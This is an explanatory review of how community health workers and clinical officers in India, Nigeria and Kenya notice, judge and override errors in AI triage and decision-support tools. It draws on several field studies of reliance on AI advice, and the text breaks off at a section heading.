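# Designing AI triage advice that minimally trained health workers can contest

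## What does it mean to contest an AI's triage advice?

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, a test or a referral. In many villages and small clinics in India, Nigeria and Kenya, the first person to do this is not a doctor and increasingly works with AI software that scores X-rays, checks clinical notes or answers typed questions. This software makes mistakes. A health worker contests its output by noticing that it may be wrong, acting on that judgement, and reporting the disagreement to someone who can respond.

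Suppose a community health worker (CHW), a local woman with a few weeks of training in basic care, visits a two-year-old boy with a fever. She enters his age, his temperature of 37.8°C and the number of days he has been ill into an app, which shows "treat at home". His mother then says that he was far hotter at dawn and that she gave him a fever syrup from the shop an hour ago. The app has no field for the syrup. If the worker makes the connection, she has a reason to think that the temperature reading understates the illness. Even then, she may trust the app over her own judgment, or the boy may have no way to reach a clinic fifteen kilometres away because his father has taken the motorbike. If she does send him to the clinic, the people who maintain the app may never learn why.

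The same gap can be a reason against a referral. If the screen had shown "refer", the mother might have explained that a nurse had examined the boy that morning and sent him home with malaria tablets.

### Who the workers are

"Minimally trained" covers a wide range of frontline workers, the non-doctors who use a tool with the patient. India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women who serve the villages they live in, are among those with the shortest training. *ASHA Update 2023* (2023), the annual count from India's National Health Systems Resource Centre (NHSRC), reports 1,003,790 ASHAs, with one rural ASHA for about every 918 people.

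Accounts of ASHAs' training differ a little. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), who studied how ASHAs in Rajasthan counsel families, report two to four weeks. *Training of ASHA Workers* (2015), the Indian health minister's answer to a question in the Lok Sabha, describes eight days of induction and twenty days of skills training within 18 months of joining, then up to 15 days of refreshers or new topics. These are plans, and not all ASHAs complete them. By NHSRC's figures, 89% of rural ASHAs but only 58% of urban ones had finished the fourth round of the core modules. Fewer than three in ten had taken the module that includes common emergencies, the one closest to triage, and 6.4% held a certificate.

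Nigeria's community health extension workers train for two to three years at colleges of health technology. Kenya's clinical officers hold a three-year diploma, and they diagnose, prescribe and deliver much of the country's primary care. A clinical officer who disagrees with an AI tool usually has her own diagnosis to set against it. An ASHA is more likely to have a suspicion and a good deal of knowledge about the household, such as who makes decisions, who can pay for a bus and what a mother-in-law objects to. Sehgal and colleagues note that designers of technology for CHWs have concentrated on data collection and adherence to protocols, and have largely not addressed this relational side of the work. Findings about one group of workers therefore need care when applied to another.

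### What the tools produce, and how to count their errors

Some tools, such as computer-aided detection (CAD) software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, return a number. A health programme picks a threshold, and patients who score at or above it go for further testing. A score alone doesn't include reasons. Workers usually don't choose the threshold, so a worker who doubts the result may disagree with the threshold rather than the score.

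With an alert, by contrast, the worker writes down her own plan first, and a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, checks it and flags a possible error. She already has a view and must decide whether to change it. A chatbot answers her question in prose. The answer depends on what she typed, and fluent wording can hide that her question left out something important. But she can also add the missing fact and ask again, which is one of the easiest ways to contest the advice.

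When the output comes down to "refer" or "treat at home", a few standard measures describe how often it is right. Here is an invented tool, applied to 1,000 invented children with fever:

| Tool's advice | Child needs referral | Child does not need referral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Treat at home | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of children needing referral whom the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the other children whom it correctly leaves at home, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of "refer" outputs that are correct, here 90 of 270, or 33%. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the need for referral is. If only 20 of the 1,000 children needed referral, the same tool would flag 18 of them along with 196 others, and its positive predictive value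 would drop to about 8%.

Two in three referrals from this tool turn out to be unnecessary. A worker who keeps seeing families come home from the hospital with nothing serious may well stop trusting it. But a child with a "refer" output is about 24 times as likely to need care as a child without one, so the advice is still worth having.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. The tool in the table gives wrong advice 190 times and right advice 810 times. A worker who always follows it leaves 10 sick children at home. If she instead rejects one output in ten at random, she refers one of those 10 children but cancels nine of the 90 correct referrals, so 18 sick children stay at home. Needless trips also rise, from 180 to 234.

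Her disagreement has to be selective, and simple algebra shows how selective. Write *Se* for the tool's sensitivity, *c* for the share of its missed cases that she catches, and *r* for the share of its correct referrals that she cancels. She leaves no more sick children at home than the tool alone would only if

(1 − *Se*) × *c* ≥ *Se* × *r*.

At 90% sensitivity, she must catch missed cases at nine times the rate at which she cancels correct referrals. That ratio rises from 1.5 at 60% sensitivity to 99 at 99%, so workers must be more selective when they contest a better tool. A worker who steps in because of the syrup is not choosing at random, but we need evidence to know whether real workers' objections look more like hers or more like the coin-flipper's.

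### Notice, judge, act, be heard

Contesting breaks into four steps, and different things block each of them.

To notice a possible error, the worker has to read the output and see that it fits badly with the patient in front of her. Some workers may struggle to read it. Recruitment rules now call for ASHAs to have ten years of schooling, but *'[We] learned how to speak with love'*, a study of refresher training in Rajasthan, cites surveys in which 17% of ASHAs in Madhya Pradesh could not read a full sentence and 30% in Uttar Pradesh had low literacy. Poor design also prevents workers from noticing errors. If the screen shows only "treat at home", the worker cannot see that the calculation used a temperature and left out the syrup.

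Judging means deciding whether the doubt is strong enough to outweigh the advice. Short training is the biggest handicap at this step, because the worker needs some estimate of her own to weigh against the AI's. Deference also gets in the way. In earlier research that Sehgal and colleagues review, ASHAs often took AI outputs to be infallible. A worker who cannot judge can still escalate by passing the case to a more qualified person, such as a nurse, who can judge it for her, or to a better-equipped facility.

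Acting on the judgement usually means an override, a decision that departs from the AI's advice. Legal duties of human oversight assume that somebody can do this. In a village, an override may depend on transport, the clinic being open, or a grandmother's consent. It also takes the worker time, and an ASHA lives on a small honorarium and task-based payments.

The last step is the easiest to leave out of a design, because the visit seems to be over. The objection may need to reach both a clinician who can help this child today and someone who can change the tool before it gives the same advice for the next child who has been given syrup. An override that leaves no record reaches neither of them. *Importance of Community Health Workers for Maternal Health Care Management*, a comparison of several countries' programmes, describes the rigid hierarchy of India's health system as an obstacle for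 the ASHA programme. An ASHA's nearest supervisor is a facilitator, and NHSRC counted 41,167 facilitators, about one for every 24 ASHAs. Only 14 states and territories had a grievance system for ASHAs at block level, the administrative tier just below the district.

### Contestability in the literature

European data-protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions about them. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, take that right as their starting point and call it "empty" by itself, since a patient who can only announce that she disagrees has gained very little. What she needs is "effective contestability", which includes the information to mount a challenge. They ground this in her interests in privacy, in freedom from discrimination and in protection from harm, and they derive four things she should be able to contest:

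- the use of her personal data, for which she needs to know the types of data and their sources;
- possible bias, for which she needs to know what data the developers trained the system on, who labelled them, and what tests for bias the system went through;
- the system's performance, for which she needs its accuracy, how testers measured it, the key indicators behind her own diagnosis, the alternatives with their probabilities, and what would lead to a reconsideration;
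- the division of labour, for which she needs to know the AI's part in the decision, the health professionals' part, and who bears legal responsibility.

Of these thirteen pieces of information, Ploug and Holm would require a clinic to tell patients only that it used AI advice, though it must be able to supply the rest to a patient who objects. They argue that the requirement does not reduce accuracy, because nobody has to trace the model's internal calculations. It does cost money, partly because organisations must train staff to explain all this.

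In the boy's village, the CHW would do the explaining. Most of the thirteen items would be of little use to her during a visit and should go to the ministry or charity that buys the tool. But three would help her immediately: the key inputs, the alternatives, and the conditions for reconsidering the advice. If a line showed that the advice was based on age, temperature and days of illness, she could see that it did not take the syrup into account.

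Alfrink and colleagues look at the whole system around a decision. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) restates their definition of contestable AI as AI that is "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life and that sets up a procedural relationship between "decision subjects", the people it affects, and "human controllers". Their framework, built from a systematic literature review, has five features and six practices, and *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* (Maoro and Geierhos, 2025) describes each one. The features are built-in safeguards against harm, controls for correcting or overriding a decision, explanations, human review on request, and tools for outside scrutiny. The practices start before any software exists, with assessing likely harms and inviting stakeholders to dispute the main design choices. Later practices include quality checks before and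 after launch and measures such as user training and third-party oversight.

The features line up fairly well with the four steps. Explanations help a worker notice and judge, override controls let her act, and review requests get her heard. In 2023, Alfrink and colleagues acknowledged that the framework lacked validation, as well as the guidance and examples practitioners needed to build from it.

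Both accounts focus mainly on the person the decision is about. In *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm also give the right to the patient. The frontline worker doesn't fit neatly into these accounts. She uses the controller's system but has little of the controller's power to change it, and a wrong output affects someone else's child.

A smaller line of work does focus on the tool's user. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020), in *Shaping Our Tools*, write about professionals, mainly lawyers who use document-sorting software in litigation. They worry about both over-reliance and under-reliance, and want users to question a system while they work with it rather than appeal separately afterwards. They borrow design principles from Hirsch and colleagues, who built an assessment tool for psychotherapists: release the system in phases to expert users who give feedback, let users trace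 a prediction back to its parts, and give them a way to record disagreement. Kluttz and colleagues acknowledge that this is a research agenda and that the evidence on whether explanations lead to correct decisions is inconclusive. Maoro and Geierhos have since adapted contestability requirements for police investigators.

Designers have reason to defer to the expertise of lawyers, therapists and detectives. It is much less obvious that an ASHA has comparable expertise, at least on clinical questions. The stronger reason to listen to her is that she was in the room and the mother talked to her.

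A health worker also contests the AI's advice on her patient's behalf, and patients seem to expect this. In *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021) ran focus groups with 87 people in the United States. Participants wanted to be able to dispute or correct an AI's recommendation, and they looked to their clinicians to guard against its errors. They were mostly white and well educated, and they had doctors in mind. Where there is no doctor, the health worker using the AI has to guard against its errors.

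Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) come closer to the village case in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, although no algorithm was involved in the places they studied. They interviewed people seeking land and housing benefits near Chennai and affordable housing around Boston. Clear information about a decision was necessary but not enough, and people managed to contest largely because charity workers, lawyers and neighbours supported them throughout the process. They call this support "accompaniment", a term from the physician Paul Farmer's work in community health, and add that those who accompany others may need accompanying themselves. This could apply to a CHW who has to contest an AI's advice while also arguing with a clinic and a family.

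A health worker acting for a patient may still disagree with the patient. Sehgal and colleagues treat an informed refusal as a legitimate outcome of family-planning advice, where the decision to delay is often the woman's. Hours matter more for a feverish two-year-old, who cannot speak for himself. The worker may be right about the syrup and right to reject "treat at home", but still have to persuade a mother who would rather wait until morning.

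## Do community health workers question what an AI tells them?

Many community health workers expect to notice when an AI is wrong, but that confidence may be misplaced. For *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 of these workers in rural India about an app that diagnoses pneumonia, and 15 were confident that they would know when it was wrong. For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed a mix of right and wrong chatbot answers to 61 ASHAs, who are community health workers in India. The women said they would follow 60% of the wrong answers.

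These two studies and a third, on explanations, asked CHWs directly what they would do with an AI's output. All three are small and share a co-author, Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University. Together they cover 117 ASHAs in two north Indian states, none of whom saw a working model's output about a real patient. The first interviews took place in 2020, before LLM chatbots were common, and the 2026 paper uses fieldwork from August 2024. The numbers may well differ for CHWs in Malawi, or for ASHAs who have since used a chatbot on their own phones for a year.

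### Why the app seemed unable to err

Okolo and colleagues interviewed ASHAs by telephone because they could not visit the villages of western Uttar Pradesh during COVID-19. Each ASHA first watched a short Hindi video in which a health worker scans a sick baby with her phone's camera, gets a diagnosis of pneumonia and gives the baby antibiotics. The script mentions that the app sometimes makes mistakes. To avoid steering people towards praise, the team made one version with an enthusiastic mother and another with a suspicious one. The answers did not differ significantly between the two versions.

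None of the 21 health workers could say what AI was. They still formed mental models of how the app worked, which they could use to predict what it would do. Nine guessed that the camera looked for visible signs such as slow breathing. Ten thought the app diagnosed pneumonia from symptoms, as they did, and four compared AI to the human brain. Eight could not see how a phone could diagnose pneumonia at all.

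Some of these guesses are quite good. The bigger problem is that the workers classed the app as a machine, and one of them said it was trustworthy for that reason. Seventeen said they would trust it, though they had just heard that it made mistakes. Several assumed that an app that could recognise pneumonia could also recognise other conditions, from diarrhoea to cancer. A thermometer measures one thing and is usually off by a fraction of a degree, whereas an image model estimates from patterns in earlier pictures and can be badly wrong about a baby who looks unlike those in the pictures.

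Not all the workers who trusted the app would defer to it. When interviewers asked whether they would believe the app or their own diagnosis if the two conflicted, six chose the app. Only one worker considered that she might not notice a wrong diagnosis.

The workers also knew that devices fail. Some had used faulty thermometers during COVID-19 screening and had learned to measure again. Twelve said they would do the same with the app, and many would keep going until its diagnosis matched the one they believed. Repeating the measurement is reasonable when a thermometer has slipped, but an image model may give the same wrong answer every time for the same baby in the same light.

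If the answers do vary between scans, stopping at the first one that agrees with the worker makes the app more likely to confirm her mistakes. Suppose an app catches 90% of pneumonia cases, its errors are independent from scan to scan, and a worker wrongly believes that a baby with pneumonia is well. A single scan would wrongly clear the baby 10% of the time. If she scans up to three times and stops as soon as one result agrees with her, the chance of a wrong all-clear rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If she instead decides beforehand to take the majority result of three scans, the chance is about 3%. And if the app stores only the last scan, the record won't show any earlier result that contradicted her.

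Other answers were safer. Two workers would put the app aside and examine the child themselves. Ten said that if a child looked seriously ill, they would go to the hospital rather than waste time on a malfunctioning app.

The workers gave all of these answers by telephone, about a device they had seen in a cartoon-like video. Okolo and colleagues doubt the 15 confident answers. They think the workers would more likely not challenge the result, given how little the workers knew about AI and how warmly they felt about it.

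### What workers saw in the explanations

One response is to show workers why the app reached its answer. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, tried this with 35 ASHAs, again in western Uttar Pradesh. Each woman photographed a yellow-tinted baby doll with a tablet, and a mock app then displayed a prediction of moderate or severe jaundice that the researchers had chosen in advance. The prediction came with two explanatory pictures imitating LIME and SHAP, common techniques for estimating which parts of an input pushed a model towards its output. The team had already simplified the pictures, translated them into Hindi and removed the red, which health posters use for danger.

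All 35 struggled. The misreadings are worth setting out, because most of these elements are standard in AI software:

| On the screen | Intended meaning | What some workers took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Colour bar running from low to high | How much a body area counted towards the prediction | How much of the baby had jaundice |
| Yellow and green boxes on the body | Areas that counted more and less | Diseased parts and healthy parts |
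| Several pictures of one baby | The original photo, plus the evidence for each severity level | Different babies, or one baby getting worse |
| "95% confidence" | How sure the model was of that severity level | A body temperature of 95°F |
| Pictures of decreasing size | Decreasing confidence | Children of different ages |
| "-0.000010" | A very small contribution against the prediction | 10 |

Only one of the 35 workers used the colour bar effectively. Workers seldom read the captions unless an interviewer asked them to, and many firmly associated colours with their meanings in public-health materials, where green meant safe and yellow meant a warning.

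The individual mistakes came from a shared one. The workers thought the pictures showed which parts of the body were ill, when the pictures actually showed which parts had influenced the prediction. Jaundice spreads towards the hands and feet as it gets worse, so a foot that isn't yellow is evidence against severe jaundice. One worker, when asked why the foot in the picture wasn't yellow, said there was less jaundice in the foot. When the picture wasn't in front of them, all the workers knew that a baby has jaundice in the whole body, but the explanation led them to disregard this.

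When an explanation went against their intuition, workers tended to doubt their own understanding of jaundice before they doubted the app. One said that "a machine can never be wrong". Others compared the app to a thermometer or a blood-pressure monitor, which give a reading without an explanation. Most already trusted the prediction, and the explanations made them trust it more.

Some workers did object, though. In the moderate case, they pointed out that the picture labelled "moderate" had more yellow boxes than the one labelled "severe", and thought that either the labels were wrong or they had misunderstood. Others said the pictures were in the wrong order. The labels and order were correct, but the women had looked carefully and noticed something that didn't fit, which is the first step in contesting an output. If a display is confusing, workers waste that effort on false alarms.

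Okolo and colleagues changed the pictures as the interviews went on. A pink colour scheme didn't help much. Replacing the colours with plain outlines and short labels helped a few of the women, who went back to looking at the baby's skin and using what they knew, but most still mistook the outlined areas for symptoms. Given these findings, the researchers' description of the improvement as drastic in their discussion seems too strong.

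Even so, the workers wanted explanations. They hoped to learn from them and to have something to show parents who doubted a diagnosis. They asked for the symptoms behind the result, which is a smaller request than an account of how the model works and may be more useful in a triage app. A worker can check a list such as "fast breathing, chest drawing in" against the child in front of her. One woman worried that too much detail would alarm families, and another wanted the explanations removed unless workers could understand them.

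A single word may also affect whether workers question the app. The closest Hindi word to "prediction" also means "prophecy", and one worker concluded from it that the app's result was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real diagnosis. The translation had this effect by accident, but her conclusion is close to what a designer would want.

The jaundice study examined workers' understanding but did not measure how often they would act on a wrong prediction. It also leaves open whether static pictures are the main problem. *Explorable Explainable AI* (Solano-Kamaiko et al., 2024) examines a different format, also for CHWs in India. An explorable explanation lets a worker test her expectations against what the AI does. In the fever case, she might change 37.8°C to 39°C and see the advice change from "treat at home" to "refer". She would then know that the advice depends heavily on the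 temperature, but she would still have to know that fever syrup lowers it to realise that the reading is unreliable. A worker who believes that the app takes everything into account could also discover that it doesn't, which a coloured picture is unlikely to teach her.

### A friend's story or an official instruction

Chatbots add a further complication because their messages have a particular tone and style. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote the same health information in four ways and gave each version to a chatbot with its own name and picture. One stated the facts plainly, another reported what most ASHAs in the area did, a third told a story about a named colleague, and the last cited Health Department guidelines under the department's emblem. The study showed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan still images of these WhatsApp chats. None had used an LLM chatbot before, which excluded users of ASHABot,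 an existing WhatsApp assistant for ASHAs.

Each woman first compared the chatbots in pairs and picked the ones she preferred. She then read four exchanges, one from each chatbot, and said whether she would follow the advice. Half of the advice was wrong. Two of her questions had clear answers in the ASHA training manual, such as when to give a vaccine. In the other two, the official answer collided with village life, as when a mother wants to give birth in a hospital and her family refuses. Wadhwa and colleagues report the results as percentages for each kind of question. Converted to counts and pooled, they look like this:

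| Framing | Times preferred, out of 61 | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 22 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| A colleague's story | 53 | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
| Health Department | 11 | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The health workers almost never caught the mistakes of the chatbot they liked best (2 of 25 answers). They liked the official chatbot least and rejected nearly all of its wrong advice (34 of 36 answers), while still following most of its right advice. The groups were small, with 11 to 21 answers each before pooling, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance.

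The condition for useful disagreement with the invented fever tool also applies here, with the chatbot's accuracy replacing the tool's sensitivity. Across all four framings, the workers rejected 40% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. At that ratio, their rejections prevent more errors than they cause only if the chatbot is right less than about 73% of the time. With the official framing, that threshold rises to about 90%. With the colleague's story, the workers rejected right advice more often than wrong advice, and they would have done better to follow all of the chatbot's advice even if it was right only a third of the time. These calculations assume that all errors are equally harmful and that a worker who rejects wrong advice then does the right thing.

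The interviews suggest how the framings worked. On familiar questions, the friendly message felt like agreement from a colleague, and one worker described her answer as a quick yes. On harder questions, workers relied on the story in place of their own knowledge. One ASHA read that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but the message added that a colleague from her own health centre had given the same advice, so she supposed it was a new rule she hadn't been trained on. The official wording made people slow down. One woman said the formal style led her to compare the message with what she knew, which was how she saw the mistake.

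Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that an authoritative voice can protect against over-reliance, and they suggest that chatbots switch to it when a worker is about to act, so a chat could begin in a friendly tone and end with a cited guideline. I'm less sure that it was authority that reduced over-reliance.

The questions came from the ASHAs' training curriculum, so when a message under the department's emblem was wrong, it misstated guidelines they had studied and could check from memory. But a story about a colleague who stopped counselling a reluctant family might be true, and nothing in the training manual could refute it. The experiment doesn't show how a worker responds when an official-sounding message is wrong about something she has never learned, which is when she most needs to be suspicious. She seems at least as likely to defer to such a message as to question it.

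The results on the harder questions are also open to doubt, because "wrong" meant contrary to the training material, and colleagues often know better than the manual what a family will accept. One ASHA said that some families are too aggressive to push. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that trusting a peer is usually sensible, but object that a chatbot can sound like a colleague without being answerable to anyone in the village, as a real colleague would be.

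### Not knowing and not being able to say

Most of the failures described so far seem to come from a lack of knowledge. The workers didn't know how an image model makes mistakes, what a percentage on the screen meant, or whether a vaccine rule had changed. Training and better screen design could help with all of that, but they would do much less for a worker who has noticed the mistake and lacks the standing to object.

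An ASHA in the Rajasthan study typed 1,000 vaccine vials when she meant 100. She apologised to her supervisor and asked how to correct it. He scolded her in front of 15 other ASHAs and told her to leave the job if she couldn't manage something so simple. After that, she stopped asking about her mistakes.

Her colleagues described milder versions of the same thing. Many turned first to another ASHA, partly because the supervisor was kilometres away and partly because a friend wouldn't judge them. Some found the official chatbot too strict for everyday doubts, and one felt it was checking her instead of helping. This complicates the case for an authoritative voice, because the framing that led workers to reject wrong advice also made them reluctant to ask questions, including follow-up questions that might expose a mistake.

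Rank probably had less influence on the yes-or-no answers. Wadhwa and colleagues had found in a pilot that quieter women fell silent in groups and others conformed, so they interviewed each ASHA alone. She had no supervisor to contradict and no family waiting for an answer, which made it unusually easy to object. The 60% acceptance of wrong advice could therefore be higher in settings where objecting has consequences.

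One obstacle to correcting an AI is time. In the pneumonia interviews, Okolo and colleagues asked whether workers would enter a corrected diagnosis into the app. Ten were willing, including one who liked the idea of educating it. Five were unwilling or uncomfortable. One explained that writing takes time and that she also had household chores, so correcting the app would be another unpaid task.

Nineteen of the 21 health workers believed that patients would trust them over the app, but they had worked for years to earn that trust and feared that a visible conflict would damage it. Three would not tell the family about a conflict or malfunction. One planned to say that she suddenly felt ill and would come back later. She might well handle the case correctly, but the mother would never learn that the diagnosis had been in doubt.

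At the same time, the workers hoped the app would give them more authority. Several expected that parents who ignored a CHW would take a diagnosis seriously once they saw it on a screen. Sehgal and colleagues found a similar hope among the 20 ASHAs they studied in Rajasthan. They had brought a chatbot for practising difficult conversations, and several of the women proposed playing its audio to reluctant family members. It is awkward for a worker to tell a relative that the phone is wrong when she has just used it to persuade them.

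*Community Health Workers Are Right to Distrust Artificial Intelligence Solutions* (Vota, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that CHWs' scepticism is rational and that the global health field is mistaken to treat it as a training gap. In one set of interviews, however, 17 of 21 workers said they would trust the app. Both can be true, because people can trust a machine's readings and still distrust the organisation that supplies it. Seven of the 21 workers thought the company behind the app shouldn't have the app's data, because they believed it was interested in money and not in their work. Many also resented the government's low pay and heavy demands. They were sceptical of the programme but not of the app's diagnoses, where scepticism would have protected patients.

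Better explanations will not enable a worker to challenge an AI's advice if the programme gives her no say. Sehgal and colleagues credit Ismail and Kumar's 2021 analysis of AI in frontline health with making workers' judgement and agency a design priority, and a system already in use shows how early designers make that choice. *Public Health Calls for/with AI* (Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues, 2023) draws on three months spent in 2022 with a Mumbai health programme that sends recorded advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of the women stop listening, and the charity can afford only a limited number of live calls to re-engage them. A model uses their listening history and details such as age and income to predict who is likely to drop out and would benefit from a call. The callers receive a weekly list of names on a phone app.

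A caller can object to a name on that list, perhaps because she knows that the woman has already given birth and moved to her parents' village. She is much less likely to object to an omission, because nothing on her screen suggests that the model left anyone out. She would notice only if she happened to know the missing woman from the hospital.

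## When health workers reject AI advice, do they reject the right advice?

Health workers in two African programmes rejected wrong AI advice somewhat more often than right advice. In Kano, Nigeria, community health extension workers rejected 66% of an LLM's unhelpful recommendations and 63% of its helpful ones. In Nairobi, Kenya, clinical officers rejected 40% of unsafe alerts and 22% of the rest. Both groups have years of training, compared with weeks for an ASHA, and both used working software with real patients. Whether their rejections made care safer depends on how often the advice was wrong, which is hard to establish.

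### Two plans for every patient in Kano

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, followed 660 patient visits at two private clinics between January and May 2025. At each visit, one of 21 community health extension workers examined the patient and wrote a note with a provisional diagnosis, the tests she wanted, and what she would prescribe depending on the results. The clinic's record system sent the note to an LLM with instructions to reply as a supervising physician would, briefly and within what the clinic could offer. The worker then revised her plan. The researchers had trained the workers to treat the feedback as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with.

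None of this affected the patient's treatment, because a physician at the clinic examined the same patient from scratch, ordered tests and prescribed. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms. After the test results came back, the physician rated the worker's two plans, labelled only A and B. In the first weeks a software error always put the original plan first, so the ratings come from later patients.

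After receiving the LLM's feedback, the workers changed a prescription for 54% of patients, a diagnosis for 41% and a test for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said that the LLM had helped them provide better care, and they reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of visits. Yet in the exit survey, 10 of 18 workers agreed that the feedback contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that workers reported so few errors because each report required a written explanation.

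The on-site physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share of plans that left out a medicine the patient needed fell by only 2.5 percentage points, from 38%. Tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. For about half the patients, the physicians expected the same amount of harm from both plans.

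The laboratory results were also discouraging. After the feedback, the workers added 27 anaemia tests, and one came back positive. About 11% of the patients screened for anaemia had it, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. The workers also dropped 30 malaria tests. This was mostly sensible in the dry season, when fewer than 3% of patients tested positive, but one of the dropped tests would have been positive. The feedback in that case was to make sure that the rapid test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. Scepticism would not have prevented this mistake, because she had misunderstood the advice.

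### Which recommendations did the workers follow?

The LLM made an average of 3.76 recommendations for change per patient, despite being instructed to be brief. To judge them, Abaluck and colleagues had another LLM, GPT-5, compare each one with the physician's plan. A recommendation counted as helpful if following it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's, and unhelpful if it would move the plan further away. By this measure, 53% were helpful and 35% unhelpful. The other 12%, such as suggestions to replace one drug the physician hadn't prescribed with another, were not clearly either.

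The workers followed 34% of all recommendations. If they had chosen at random, they would have followed helpful and unhelpful ones equally often, and they came close to that, with 37% and 34%. The averages hide some differences between types of advice. Converted to numbers per 100 patients, the results look like this:

| Type of recommendation | Helpful, given | Helpful, rejected | Unhelpful, given | Unhelpful, rejected |
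|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 49 | 24 (48%) | 43 | 28 (65%) |
| Laboratory tests | 37 | 19 (52%) | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| Advice for the patient | 36 | 24 (66%) | 16 | 14 (89%) |
| History and examination | 73 | 56 (76%) | 22 | 17 (77%) |
| All types | 198 | 124 (63%) | 132 | 88 (66%) |

The workers showed some judgement about prescriptions and about advice for the patient, such as warning signs or a referral, but almost none about laboratory tests, where the LLM also did worst. Per 100 patients, they accepted 22 unhelpful test recommendations and 18 helpful ones, so their decisions about tests would have been closer to the physicians' if they had ignored all the LLM's test recommendations. Workers may see little reason to argue with a test they doubt because adding a cheap test feels safe, whereas an unneeded drug might hurt someone.

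Two features of the study limit how far these rates apply elsewhere. The workers weren't treating anyone, so they had no patient asking for an injection and no consequences to fear. They were also working beyond their usual role. In 77% of visits, the worker said that outside the study she would have referred the patient to a physician. Her judgement may well be better on cases she would normally handle herself.

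### Why the notes looked better than the care

Academic physicians who later read the Kano notes saw a larger improvement after the feedback than the physicians in the clinic did. They reviewed 59 patients for whom the on-site physician had reported either serious expected harm in the original plan or a large change between the original plan and the one written after feedback. Two reviewers read each case without knowing which plan came first. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate fell by 16 percentage points after the feedback. The on-site physicians, rating the same 59 patients, found errors in 93% of the original plans and a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. The two groups agreed on whether a plan risked short-term harm barely more often than expected by chance.

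Much of the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Abaluck and colleagues reproduce the feedback about a woman with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The LLM's first recommendation was to measure her blood pressure again, and treat it if it stayed high, before giving her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise it further. A reviewer sees a worrying blood pressure in the record and a revised plan that deals with it, but a physician who has met the woman may think she came about her leg and is unlikely to keep taking tablets for a condition she can't feel.

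That is one of the explanations Abaluck and colleagues offer. The other is that the reviewers, who had four years of postgraduate training, understood the long-term risks better. The data don't show who was right. The designers had already taken a side, though, because their prompt described hypertension as a low priority unless the patient also showed signs of severe heart disease. A worker who put off dealing with the blood pressure would have been rejecting the tool's advice but acting in line with its designers' instructions.

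A more general problem with judging AI advice from notes is that the LLM and the reviewer both rely on what the worker wrote. If she never asked about a cough, neither can detect the omission, and feedback that makes the note complete and consistent looks to the reviewer like better care. The on-site physician can ask the patient about the cough, but most of the evidence from Nairobi comes from reviewers who read notes.

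### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers. In February 2024 it added an LLM tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. In the first version, officers had to press a button to get advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had used this version. The LLM made a harmful recommendation in 115 of these visits, and officers at least partly adopted 67 (58%) of the harmful recommendations. They acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

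The officers' choices about which advice to follow look worse than chance, but habit or haste could produce much of this pattern without anyone weighing the advice. When the researchers re-examined the recommendations rated most harmful, they found that many endorsed a test or treatment already in the officer's plan. An officer who changes nothing is counted as following such advice, but as rejecting good advice to correct something. Officers changed nothing in 62% of the visits.

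Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that officers no longer had to ask for its advice. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the new version runs whenever the officer finishes one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the investigations, the diagnosis or the medicines. It sends everything she has typed so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

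- Green appears as a tick and means that the model found no concerns.
- Yellow appears as a ringing bell and means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up about a critical problem. She must acknowledge it before she can continue, but she may then leave her plan as it was.

Penda's team separated the colours by defining each level in the prompt and adding examples, without using a numerical threshold. A missing temperature or pulse, for instance, should always produce a red alert, because an officer can't choose tests sensibly without them. Early versions also showed red when the officer had left questions out of the patient's history. Korom and colleagues thought these alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the officers' way of working too much, so the team made the rule more lenient. They had found that when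 there are too many alerts, officers may start to ignore them, including important ones.

Timing affected whether officers could act on the advice. The team first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the next steps and found it uncomfortable to take them back. The team also added the green tick later. Without it, officers waited in case an alert was still coming.

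### Fewer errors on paper, no clear change in patients

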